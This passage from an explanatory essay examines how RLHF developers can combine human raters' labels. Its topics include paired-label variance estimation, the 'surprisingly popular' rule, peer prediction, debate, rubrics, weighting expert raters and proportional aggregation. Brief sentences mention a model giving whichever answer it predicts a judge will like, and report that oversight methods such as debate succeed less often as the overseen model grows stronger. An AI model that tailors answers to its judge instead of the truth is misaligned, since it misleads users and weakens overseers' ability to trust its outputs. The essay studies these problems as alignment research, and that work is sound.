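Knowing that two labels came from the same person helps, even if the developer knows nothing else about that person. A developer can't recover the average reward from anonymous comparisons, and Shirali and colleagues prove that the usual kinds of estimator can't even recover from them how much different types of raters differ. Pairs of labels from the same rater make it possible to recover that difference.

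Their method trains a model to predict the chance that one rater makes two given choices. Let J₁ be the predicted chance that a rater would choose Philadelphia over Harrisburg on two separate occasions, and J₂ the chance that the same rater would choose Philadelphia once and Harrisburg once, in that order. The variance between raters in the probability of choosing Philadelphia is then

J₁ − (J₁ + J₂)².

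The variance differs between the two groups that anonymous data couldn't tell apart. If every rater picks Philadelphia with probability 0.7, J₁ is 0.49 and J₂ is 0.21, so the variance is zero. If 70 of 100 raters always pick it and the other 30 never do, J₁ is 0.7 and J₂ is zero, so the variance is 0.21.

Shirali and colleagues convert this figure into V, the variance of the reward difference between raters, and use it to correct direct preference optimization. If d is the average difference in reward between two answers, the corrected model predicts a pooled share of about

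σ(d) + ½ · σ″(d) · V,

where σ″ is the second derivative of the logistic curve. When raters differ, a given share implies a larger average gap than the ordinary formula suggests. For a share of 60% and a variance of 1, the gap rises from 0.41 to 0.53. In a simulation with three types of raters, the ordinary method favoured compromise answers, while the corrected one favoured the answers with the highest average reward.

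With only two answers, however, the correction can't reverse the majority's preference if V is below 4. It changes how far apart the answers are, but it can change their order only when there are more than two. Pairing labels shows that raters differ consistently, but not which of them are experts.

The average reward can be learned if every pair has a label from every type of rater. When each type follows the Bradley-Terry model and all types count equally, the method is to keep only the pairs on which every type agrees. With the experts and lay raters from the earlier examples, both types choose the true answer in 0.95 × 0.30 = 28.5% of cases, and both choose the false answer in 0.05 × 0.70 = 3.5%. The log odds, log(28.5/3.5) or about 2.10, are exactly the sum of the two types' reward differences, 2.94 and −0.85. Halving this gives an average of 1.05 in favour of the true answer, however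 few experts there are in the wider pool.

The other 68% of the pairs go unused. Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three types of rater, a method that trains the policy directly must discard every disagreement to reliably find the best policy. In a test with Llama 3 8B and simulated raters who preferred answers of different lengths, their method's reward agreed with the true average on 93.9% of pairs, compared with 89.6% for ordinary training. They redrew the simulated labels until all types agreed, so the comparison doesn't account for the data lost by discarding labels.

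Training a separate reward model for each type uses all the labels. The developer can average the resulting rewards and use the average to relabel the data. This requires more training and storage, but it lets the developer use only the experts' reward on questions of fact.

The average reward that Shirali and colleagues aim for can still favour the false answer. It favoured the true answer in the example above because experts counted as much as all the lay raters together. If each person counts equally and 10% are experts, the average is 0.1 × 2.94 − 0.9 × 0.85, or about −0.47, which favours the false answer. Experts would have to make up about 22% of raters for the true answer to win. This is lower than the 31% threshold for pooled labels because experts choose more consistently, which counts as a stronger preference in the average.

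### What raters expect others to answer

Experts often know that a misconception is common, while the people who hold it tend to think most others agree with them. Prelec, Seung and McCoy use this difference to find the right answer without knowing who the experts are. Each person answers the question and predicts how others will answer. Their rule picks the "surprisingly popular" answer, which more people choose than the group predicted.

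Suppose 70% of raters choose Philadelphia and 30% choose Harrisburg. On average, those who choose Philadelphia predict that 80% of raters will choose it, and those who choose Harrisburg predict that 75% will choose Philadelphia. The average prediction for Philadelphia is 0.7 × 80% + 0.3 × 75% = 78.5%, which leaves 21.5% for Harrisburg. Harrisburg's actual share of 30% is higher than predicted, so the rule picks Harrisburg.

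The reasoning behind the rule assumes that raters agree on how people would answer in each possible case. Suppose they all think that 90% would choose Philadelphia if it were the capital and 70% would if it were not, and that both cases are equally likely before anyone consults their own memory. Raters whose memory suggests Philadelphia use Bayes' rule to put the chance that it is the capital at 56%, and they expect 81% of people to choose it. Raters whose memory suggests Harrisburg put the chance that Philadelphia is the capital at 25% and expect 75% to choose it.

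| | If Harrisburg is the capital | If Philadelphia is the capital |
|---|---|---|
| Share who choose Philadelphia | 70% | 90% |
| Average prediction of that share | 79% | 81% |
| Surprisingly popular answer | Harrisburg | Philadelphia |

Every prediction is a weighted average of 70% and 90%, so it falls between them, while the actual share is either 70% or 90%. The rule therefore gives the right answer in both cases, even though most people choose Philadelphia in both. In principle, the rule doesn't need any minimum share of experts.

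The rule works only if the experts anticipate the misconception. When lay raters predict that 80% will choose Philadelphia, the experts must predict at least about 47%. If the 30% who chose Harrisburg thought the answer was common knowledge and predicted that only 30% would choose Philadelphia, the average prediction would fall to 65%. Philadelphia's actual share of 70% would then make it surprisingly popular, and the rule would pick it.

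The rule also needs many raters on the same pair. With 100 raters, the standard error of the share choosing Philadelphia is 4.6 percentage points, so a 9-point difference between the actual and predicted shares is only about two standard errors. Because collecting that many labels is costly, a developer could reserve the method for prompts on which raters disagree, but would then miss misconceptions that nearly every rater shares.

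Peer prediction uses a related idea to reward honesty. In the classical version, a rater's answer determines a forecast of what another rater will say, and a proper scoring rule sets the rater's pay according to the forecast's accuracy. In the example above, someone who remembers Harrisburg expects another rater to choose Philadelphia with 75% probability. Answering "Harrisburg" produces a forecast of 75%, and answering "Philadelphia" produces one of 81%. Under the logarithmic rule, the honest answer earns −0.562 on average and the false one −0.574, so honesty pays better even though most people will say Philadelphia. Real raters might not notice such a small difference.

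*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) uses peer-prediction scores to rank a language model's responses, then trains on the resulting pairs with methods such as direct preference optimization. Peer prediction's classical guarantee of honesty requires all participants to have the same prior beliefs. The paper calls this assumption unrealistic and proves that a large and diverse pool of participants can replace it.

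The guarantee concerns honesty, so it does not correct sincere misconceptions. A lay rater who believes that Philadelphia is the capital does best by saying so. Peer prediction could help against a model that can produce the correct answer but gives one it predicts a judge will like. If the participating models all learned the same mistake from their training text, honest answers would repeat it.

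### Giving raters more to go on

Instead of searching for experts, a developer can try to turn lay raters into experts for the length of a question. Suppose a share s of them look up the answer and then choose correctly 95% of the time, while the rest stay at 30%. In a pool with 10% experts, the share of labels for the true answer is

p = 0.095 + 0.9 × (0.30 + 0.65s) = 0.365 + 0.585s,

which passes one half when s is above 23%. The experts and the lay raters who checked then make up 31% of the pool, the same threshold as before.

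Raters with a misconception may see no reason to check, so optional checking could be rarest where it would help most. If checking were required and took five minutes per prompt, it would add 2,750 hours of work for a dataset of roughly 33,000 prompts, the number used to train the InstructGPT reward model.

More time would probably have helped the hurried evaluators in Wen and colleagues' experiment, but it isn't always enough. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that people can give poor feedback on hard examples even with perfect information and extended time. It also reports that knowledge workers increasingly pass their work to chatbots. An AI assistant can create errors that raters share. If every rater follows the same assistant and it is wrong on one question in ten, they will all be wrong on the same questions.

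Debate is meant to reduce that dependence by having AI systems argue for opposing answers and point out each other's mistakes. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) tests whether a judge gives a stronger model's answer a better reward label after a debate than after hearing from a single adviser or seeing the answer alone, and concludes that it does. It also cites a 2025 study by Engels and colleagues of four oversight games, in which debate had the highest success rate at a fixed difference in ability, but every method became less successful as the model under oversight grew stronger. A debate about Pennsylvania should work well, because the side arguing for Harrisburg can cite evidence that a lay rater can follow. Debate will help less when only an expert can judge the evidence.

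Another option is to leave the raters as they are and correct for what they are likely to miss. *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback* adjusts the Bradley-Terry model for how closely a rater's choices should match their true preferences, given their knowledge and judgement. In a setting where raters were likely to be unreliable, this produced rewards that gave more weight to factual accuracy than existing methods.

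To see how such a correction could work, suppose raters notice only a quarter of the difference in accuracy between two answers, and an ordinary fit gives accuracy a weight of 0.5. Dividing by a quarter gives a corrected weight of 2. The developer needs a way to estimate that quarter, such as gold questions. A larger weight on accuracy also doesn't correct raters who are wrong about which city is the capital. If they see Philadelphia as the accurate answer, quadrupling the weight makes the error worse.

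### Scoring truth separately

In a pooled comparison, a rater makes a single choice that reflects truth, tone and length together. A developer can instead score truth separately and use raters' preferences for the rest, for example by adding a bonus for correct answers to the pooled reward. When 10% of raters are experts, the true answer's reward is 0.55 below the false answer's, so any bonus above 0.55 puts the true answer ahead. Where 95% of labels favour the false answer, the gap is 2.94, and the bonus must exceed that. The developer can avoid choosing a bonus size by rejecting false answers first and using preferences only to rank the remaining ones.

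The truth score needs a better source than the same lay raters, because asking them a separate question about accuracy doesn't remove their misconceptions. Hosking and colleagues found that assertive wording distorts raters' answers even when the instructions ask only about errors. For mathematics and code, a program can often check the result. Direct scoring has replaced pooled comparisons most in these fields, through the correctness rewards used for reasoning models.

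For open-ended prompts, an expert can write a rubric, a list of what a good answer must include and avoid. A rubric for the Pennsylvania prompt would require the answer to name Harrisburg, and a lay rater or a language model could then apply it without knowing the capital. One rubric covers any number of answers to a prompt, whereas comparing every pair of nine answers takes 36 judgements. The approach fails where experts disagree or the rubric is wrong, and it can't reward merits that the rubric's author didn't think of. Writing a rubric for every prompt is expensive, so developers would have to choose which subjects to cover.

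Separate scoring can also show when a reward model has learned what people like at the expense of what is true. Frick, Li and colleagues, in *A New Benchmark for Evaluating Reward Models and LLM Judges*, test preference and correctness separately. One part of their benchmark has 16,038 pairs with human preferences from Chatbot Arena, and the other has 2,555 prompts with 32 responses each, all labeled for verifiable correctness. A high score on the first part and a low one on the second would be a warning sign, but it wouldn't prove that raters' mistakes were the cause, because the two parts use different prompts.

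Pooled comparisons remain in use where no such check exists. Cai and Li wrote in 2025 that major companies employ teams of full-time raters, and that ChatGPT occasionally asks its users to choose between two answers. Liu and colleagues wrote the same year that quality control usually means inspection by experts, after which each rater's labels are pooled with other people's and often with AI-generated data. Some developers also let raters do more than choose. Meta, for instance, let raters for Llama 3 edit the answer they preferred. If both answers name the wrong city, an expert can then write in the right one, which choosing between them could not supply.

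## Should expert judgments count for more?

Even when a developer knows which raters are experts on a question, whether their choices should outweigh everyone else's depends on what raters are there to do. Coyne distinguishes three roles for raters and finds that published work on RLHF mixes them together.

### Three roles for a rater

In the first role, raters apply the designers' judgment to more cases than the designers have time for, and the designers may overrule them. In the second, a rater's choice is evidence about the world or about what a community thinks. In the third, raters have authority. Their choice gives the developer a reason to act even if the choice is wrong, because they represent the public, as members of a "mini-legislature" would. Coyne doubts that a lone rater could have such authority. This authority requires a random or representative group, and probably also a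 developer who has agreed to be bound by the result.

| Role | Whom to select | How to check the labels | How to combine them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extending the designers' judgment | People likely to judge as the designers would | Agreement with the designers' labels or between raters | One verdict per pair is usually enough |
| Evidence about a fact | People who know the subject | Agreement between raters | One verdict per pair is usually enough |
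| Evidence about public opinion | A representative sample | Neither kind of agreement | Keep the percentages |
| Authority | A random, representative sample | Neither kind of agreement | Whatever is fair, with majority rule as a common default |

The question about the capital of Pennsylvania is factual, so the developer should choose raters who know state capitals. A representative sample would instead show accurately that 70% of people say Philadelphia. Raters have no authority over the answer, because a vote can't change which city is the capital. Coyne uses Condorcet-style reasoning to defend a single verdict on factual questions, so his advice on combining labels works only if the selected raters know the subject. Unselected raters would produce the verdict "Philadelphia", and the agreement among seven of the ten would look like confirmation.

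The earlier pair of answers both name Harrisburg and differ mainly in length. Knowing more about Pennsylvania doesn't entitle a rater to a larger say in how long the answer should be. Coyne leaves style mostly to the designers, because a company has an interest in how its product talks, although raters may know more about what customers like.

Real projects often leave the raters' role unclear. Coyne points out that the InstructGPT researchers said they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and that they favoured contractors who agreed with them at least 75% of the time. But they also told the contractors to make sure outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", without saying by whose standard. He suggests that instructions like this may partly explain why raters often agree little.

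### Why beliefs and tastes call for different weights

The case for giving experts more weight on facts rests on the difference between beliefs and tastes. In *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2013) write that tastes cannot be wrong, whereas incompatible beliefs may mean that someone is mistaken. Raters who disagree about Pennsylvania's geography generally all want a true answer, and a lay rater who checked a map would change their label to match the expert's. Giving the expert's label more weight therefore serves the lay rater's own aim. This argument doesn't extend to a taste for short answers, because giving that taste less weight just overrides what the rater wants.

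The extra weight needed may be modest. In the earlier pool with 10% experts, the two answers tie when each expert's label counts four times as much as a lay rater's, and the true answer scores higher at any weight above four.

On contested values, there is no answer key from which to calculate such a weight. Shirali and colleagues also prove a result about which ways of combining raters' rewards make sense at all. Since only differences in reward affect choices, raising all of one type of rater's rewards by the same constant changes nothing in the data, so a sensible combined ranking shouldn't depend on that constant. Under weak conditions, such as continuity, only an affine combination passes this test, meaning a weighted sum plus a constant:

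f(r₁, …, rₙ) = w₁r₁ + … + wₙrₙ + k.

The test excludes some attractive rules, such as choosing the answer whose least satisfied type of rater is best off. Suppose one type values answers a and b at 0 and 2, and another values them at 3 and 2. The lowest values are 0 for a and 2 for b, so this rule picks b. If we add 10 to both of the first type's values, its choices stay the same, but the lowest values become 3 and 2 and the rule picks a. The average value of b is half a unit higher than that of a in both cases.

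The theorem doesn't specify the weights, so a ratio of nine to one satisfies it as well as equal weights do. Shirali and colleagues choose the unweighted average on moral grounds, saying that unequal weights require strong justification and are rare in practice. Their proof doesn't distinguish rewards based on false beliefs from other rewards. Better knowledge could plausibly justify giving some raters more weight when they judge which city is the capital, but not when they judge how long the answer should be.

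There is also some evidence that ignoring minority judgments makes training less effective. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (2025) compared ways of handling disagreement among raters when training a model to be less toxic. Keeping every rating reduced measured toxicity by 0.242, averaging the ratings by 0.229, majority voting by 0.158, and requiring full consensus by 0.039. The experiment didn't test whether minority ratings should count equally.

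Knowledge can matter for value-laden questions too, and the people who have it may have no credentials. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) relays a 2023 argument that the majority may systematically misjudge a statement when the group it targets is a minority of the raters. Members of that group may know from experience what a phrase implies. In *The Value of Disagreement in AI Design, Evaluation, and Alignment*, Fazelpour and Fleisher (2025) caution that belonging to a group is not the same as having the insight associated with it. They also argue that disagreement is informative on complex factual tasks as well as subjective ones, and that majority voting can discard the views of the people who know most.

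### Answers that mix facts and values

Coyne recommends splitting the rating task into separate dimensions and assigning each to suitable raters. People with the relevant knowledge would judge whether a medication dose is correct, and the designers would judge tone. Medical advice is a hard test of this proposal because the best advice depends on both the drug and the patient.

Suppose two raters compare an answer recommending a drug with one advising against it. The first wants to sleep better and is 90% sure the drug causes drowsiness. The second wants to stay alert and is 90% sure it is a stimulant. Each values the desired effect at 1, the opposite effect at −2 and taking nothing at 0. Both expect the drug to be worth 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 2 = 0.7, so both choose the answer that recommends it.

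The label is unanimous, but at least one rater is wrong about the drug. Economists call this spurious unanimity, which Mongin (2016) analysed in a paper written in 1997. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler illustrate it with two people who agree to a duel because each is at least 85% sure of winning. In *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* (2001), they propose that a unanimous choice should bind society only when it involves beliefs that everyone shares. Under that condition, society can average beliefs and tastes separately. Whichever effect the drug has, one rater values it at 1 and the other at −2. The average is −0.5, so the drug now ranks below taking nothing.

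Separating facts from values also lets the facts come from experts and the values from the patient. If pharmacologists are 99% sure that a drug causes drowsiness, the drug is worth 0.97 to someone who wants to sleep and −1.97 to someone who wants to stay alert. A single pooled reward for "recommends the drug" gives the same score for both people. With facts and values separate, a chatbot can ask which the user wants, or state the effect and leave the choice to the user.

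Facts and values are harder to separate when people disagree about which facts deserve attention. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) describes value conflicts as partly disputes over which facts matter and how. A pharmacologist can say how often a drug blurs vision, but whether an answer should lead with that risk may depend on whether the patient drives for a living. Experts can reject a dangerous dose without settling which risks an answer should emphasize.

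Someone must also decide how much accuracy counts against warmth or brevity. Coyne leaves this open, but notes that a single overall reward already contains an unstated trade-off between them. He also allows for cases where a question has a factual answer but the public should decide whether a chatbot gives it, such as who won the 2020 US presidential election. A representative group could reasonably decide whether the model answers or declines, but the group would not have authority over who won.

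### Bad credentials, divided experts and the power to certify

Credentials don't always show who knows the answer. Suppose a developer accepts labels only from people with a certain qualification, and some of them know no more than lay raters. By the earlier threshold, the correct answer still scores higher if more than 31% of the qualified raters are real experts, so even a poor credential can help. It can also do harm if everyone who holds it learned the same outdated doctrine. It is better to base weights on raters' accuracy on gold questions than on their credentials. Equal weights don't avoid the problem, because using them on a factual question amounts to guessing that everyone is equally reliable.

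Experts also disagree. In MultiPref, pairs of experts did so about half the time. Their judgments can still deserve extra weight if they are more accurate than those of other raters. When experts are divided because the evidence is unclear, a good answer should say so, and a rater can reward one that does. Agreement among experts can also mislead. Suppose an illness has three equally likely causes, and a treatment works for the first and third but not the second. One doctor has ruled out the first cause and another has ruled out the third. Both put the chance of success at 50%, but their combined evidence shows that the cause is the second one and the treatment will fail. Mongin and Pivato named this problem complementary ignorance. *Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) discusses it as a difficulty for the proposal that unanimous preferences should be binding where beliefs agree.

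The two doctors would discover the mistake by talking to each other, but not by casting more votes. Fazelpour and Fleisher therefore recommend that raters share their reasons as well as their verdicts, and that designers plan who sees whose views. A developer could first collect independent labels, so that raters don't copy a confident colleague, and then let the experts discuss the pairs they disagree on.

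The objection about control is harder to answer, because whoever chooses which raters to filter out can change what the model learns. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found that removing highly inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. They argue that many labels don't express real preferences, so there may be good reasons to filter. But Coyne says that a company might claim to defer to independent experts while picking those who agree with it, and so appear to shed responsibility for decisions it still controls.

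The best reply to the objection that expert weights give power to whoever certifies the experts is that somebody already chooses the raters, and weighting the chosen raters equally hides this power without removing it. Developers can limit it by publishing the selection criteria and gold questions, letting outsiders check them, and giving experts extra weight only on claims that evidence can settle. These safeguards are much less reassuring where outsiders can't verify the answers, because the certifiers' own judgment is then the only test of who is an expert.

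### Representing disagreement in proportion

Another approach is to guarantee some probability to each group's preferred answer. In *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025) consider two groups of almost equal size that prefer different answers. Training on the reward without a KL penalty gives all the probability to the slightly larger group's answer. Kim, Zhang and colleagues want each answer's probability to be at least some fixed fraction of the share of raters who like it best.

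Anonymous comparisons don't reveal these shares, but they do limit them. If 45% of raters prefer an answer to one of its rivals, at most 45% can rank it first. For each answer a, Kim and colleagues take the lowest such figure and make the answer's probability proportional to it:

u(a) = min p(a, c) over all other answers c, and π(a) = u(a)/Σu.

In the earlier example with the truth, a misconception and a worse error, experts were 55% of raters. The values of u for these answers are 0.55, 0.45 and 0, so the model gives the truth 55% of the time and the misconception 45%. The Bradley-Terry reward ranked the misconception first.

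The method can't be proportional and also guarantee that an answer which beats every rival by a majority always wins, because the other answers would then get no probability. A further parameter moves probability towards the majority's choice. On film rankings from 1,297 people, the most proportional version of the method beat a random recommendation 60% of the time, and even the film that fell furthest short received, on average, 49% of its proportional share. Ordinary RLHF beat a random recommendation 78% of the time but gave some films none of their share. In tests on a language model, with GPT-4.1 standing in for the raters, the method was clearly more proportional than direct preference optimization for disagreements about style (0.50 against 0.38), but only slightly more for those about expertise (0.14 against 0.13).

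Proportionality is appealing for films and writing styles, where variety lets more people get what they like. When a factual question has two answers, the model gives each at a rate equal to its pooled share. This limits the damage from a popular error but also prevents a better-informed majority from removing an error. In the pool with 10% experts, the model gives the true answer 36.5% of the time, compared with 1.2% after ordinary training with a weak KL penalty and the starting model's 75%. With 40% experts, it gives the true answer 56% of the time, compared with 97% under ordinary training.

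People who believe that Philadelphia is the capital gain nothing when a chatbot repeats it to 63.5% of the users who ask, because their interest was in learning the right answer. Even when the facts are uncertain, sampling answers in proportion to their probability is a poor way to express doubt. If the evidence makes one of two answers 70% likely, a chatbot that always gives that answer is right 70% of the time, while one that samples in proportion is right 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of the time. Stating the probability gives the user more information than either approach.

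Halpern and colleagues list other ways to represent disagreement, such as showing several answers side by side or choosing a model that matches the user's stated preference. Showing several answers can help the reader see a real conflict of values. On the Pennsylvania prompt, a chatbot can mention the popular belief and still say that it is false. Matching the user is riskier because it may reinforce what people already think, as Halpern and colleagues warn. Shirali and colleagues allow that one policy for everyone may be better where a shared notion of truth or safety matters more than individual preference.
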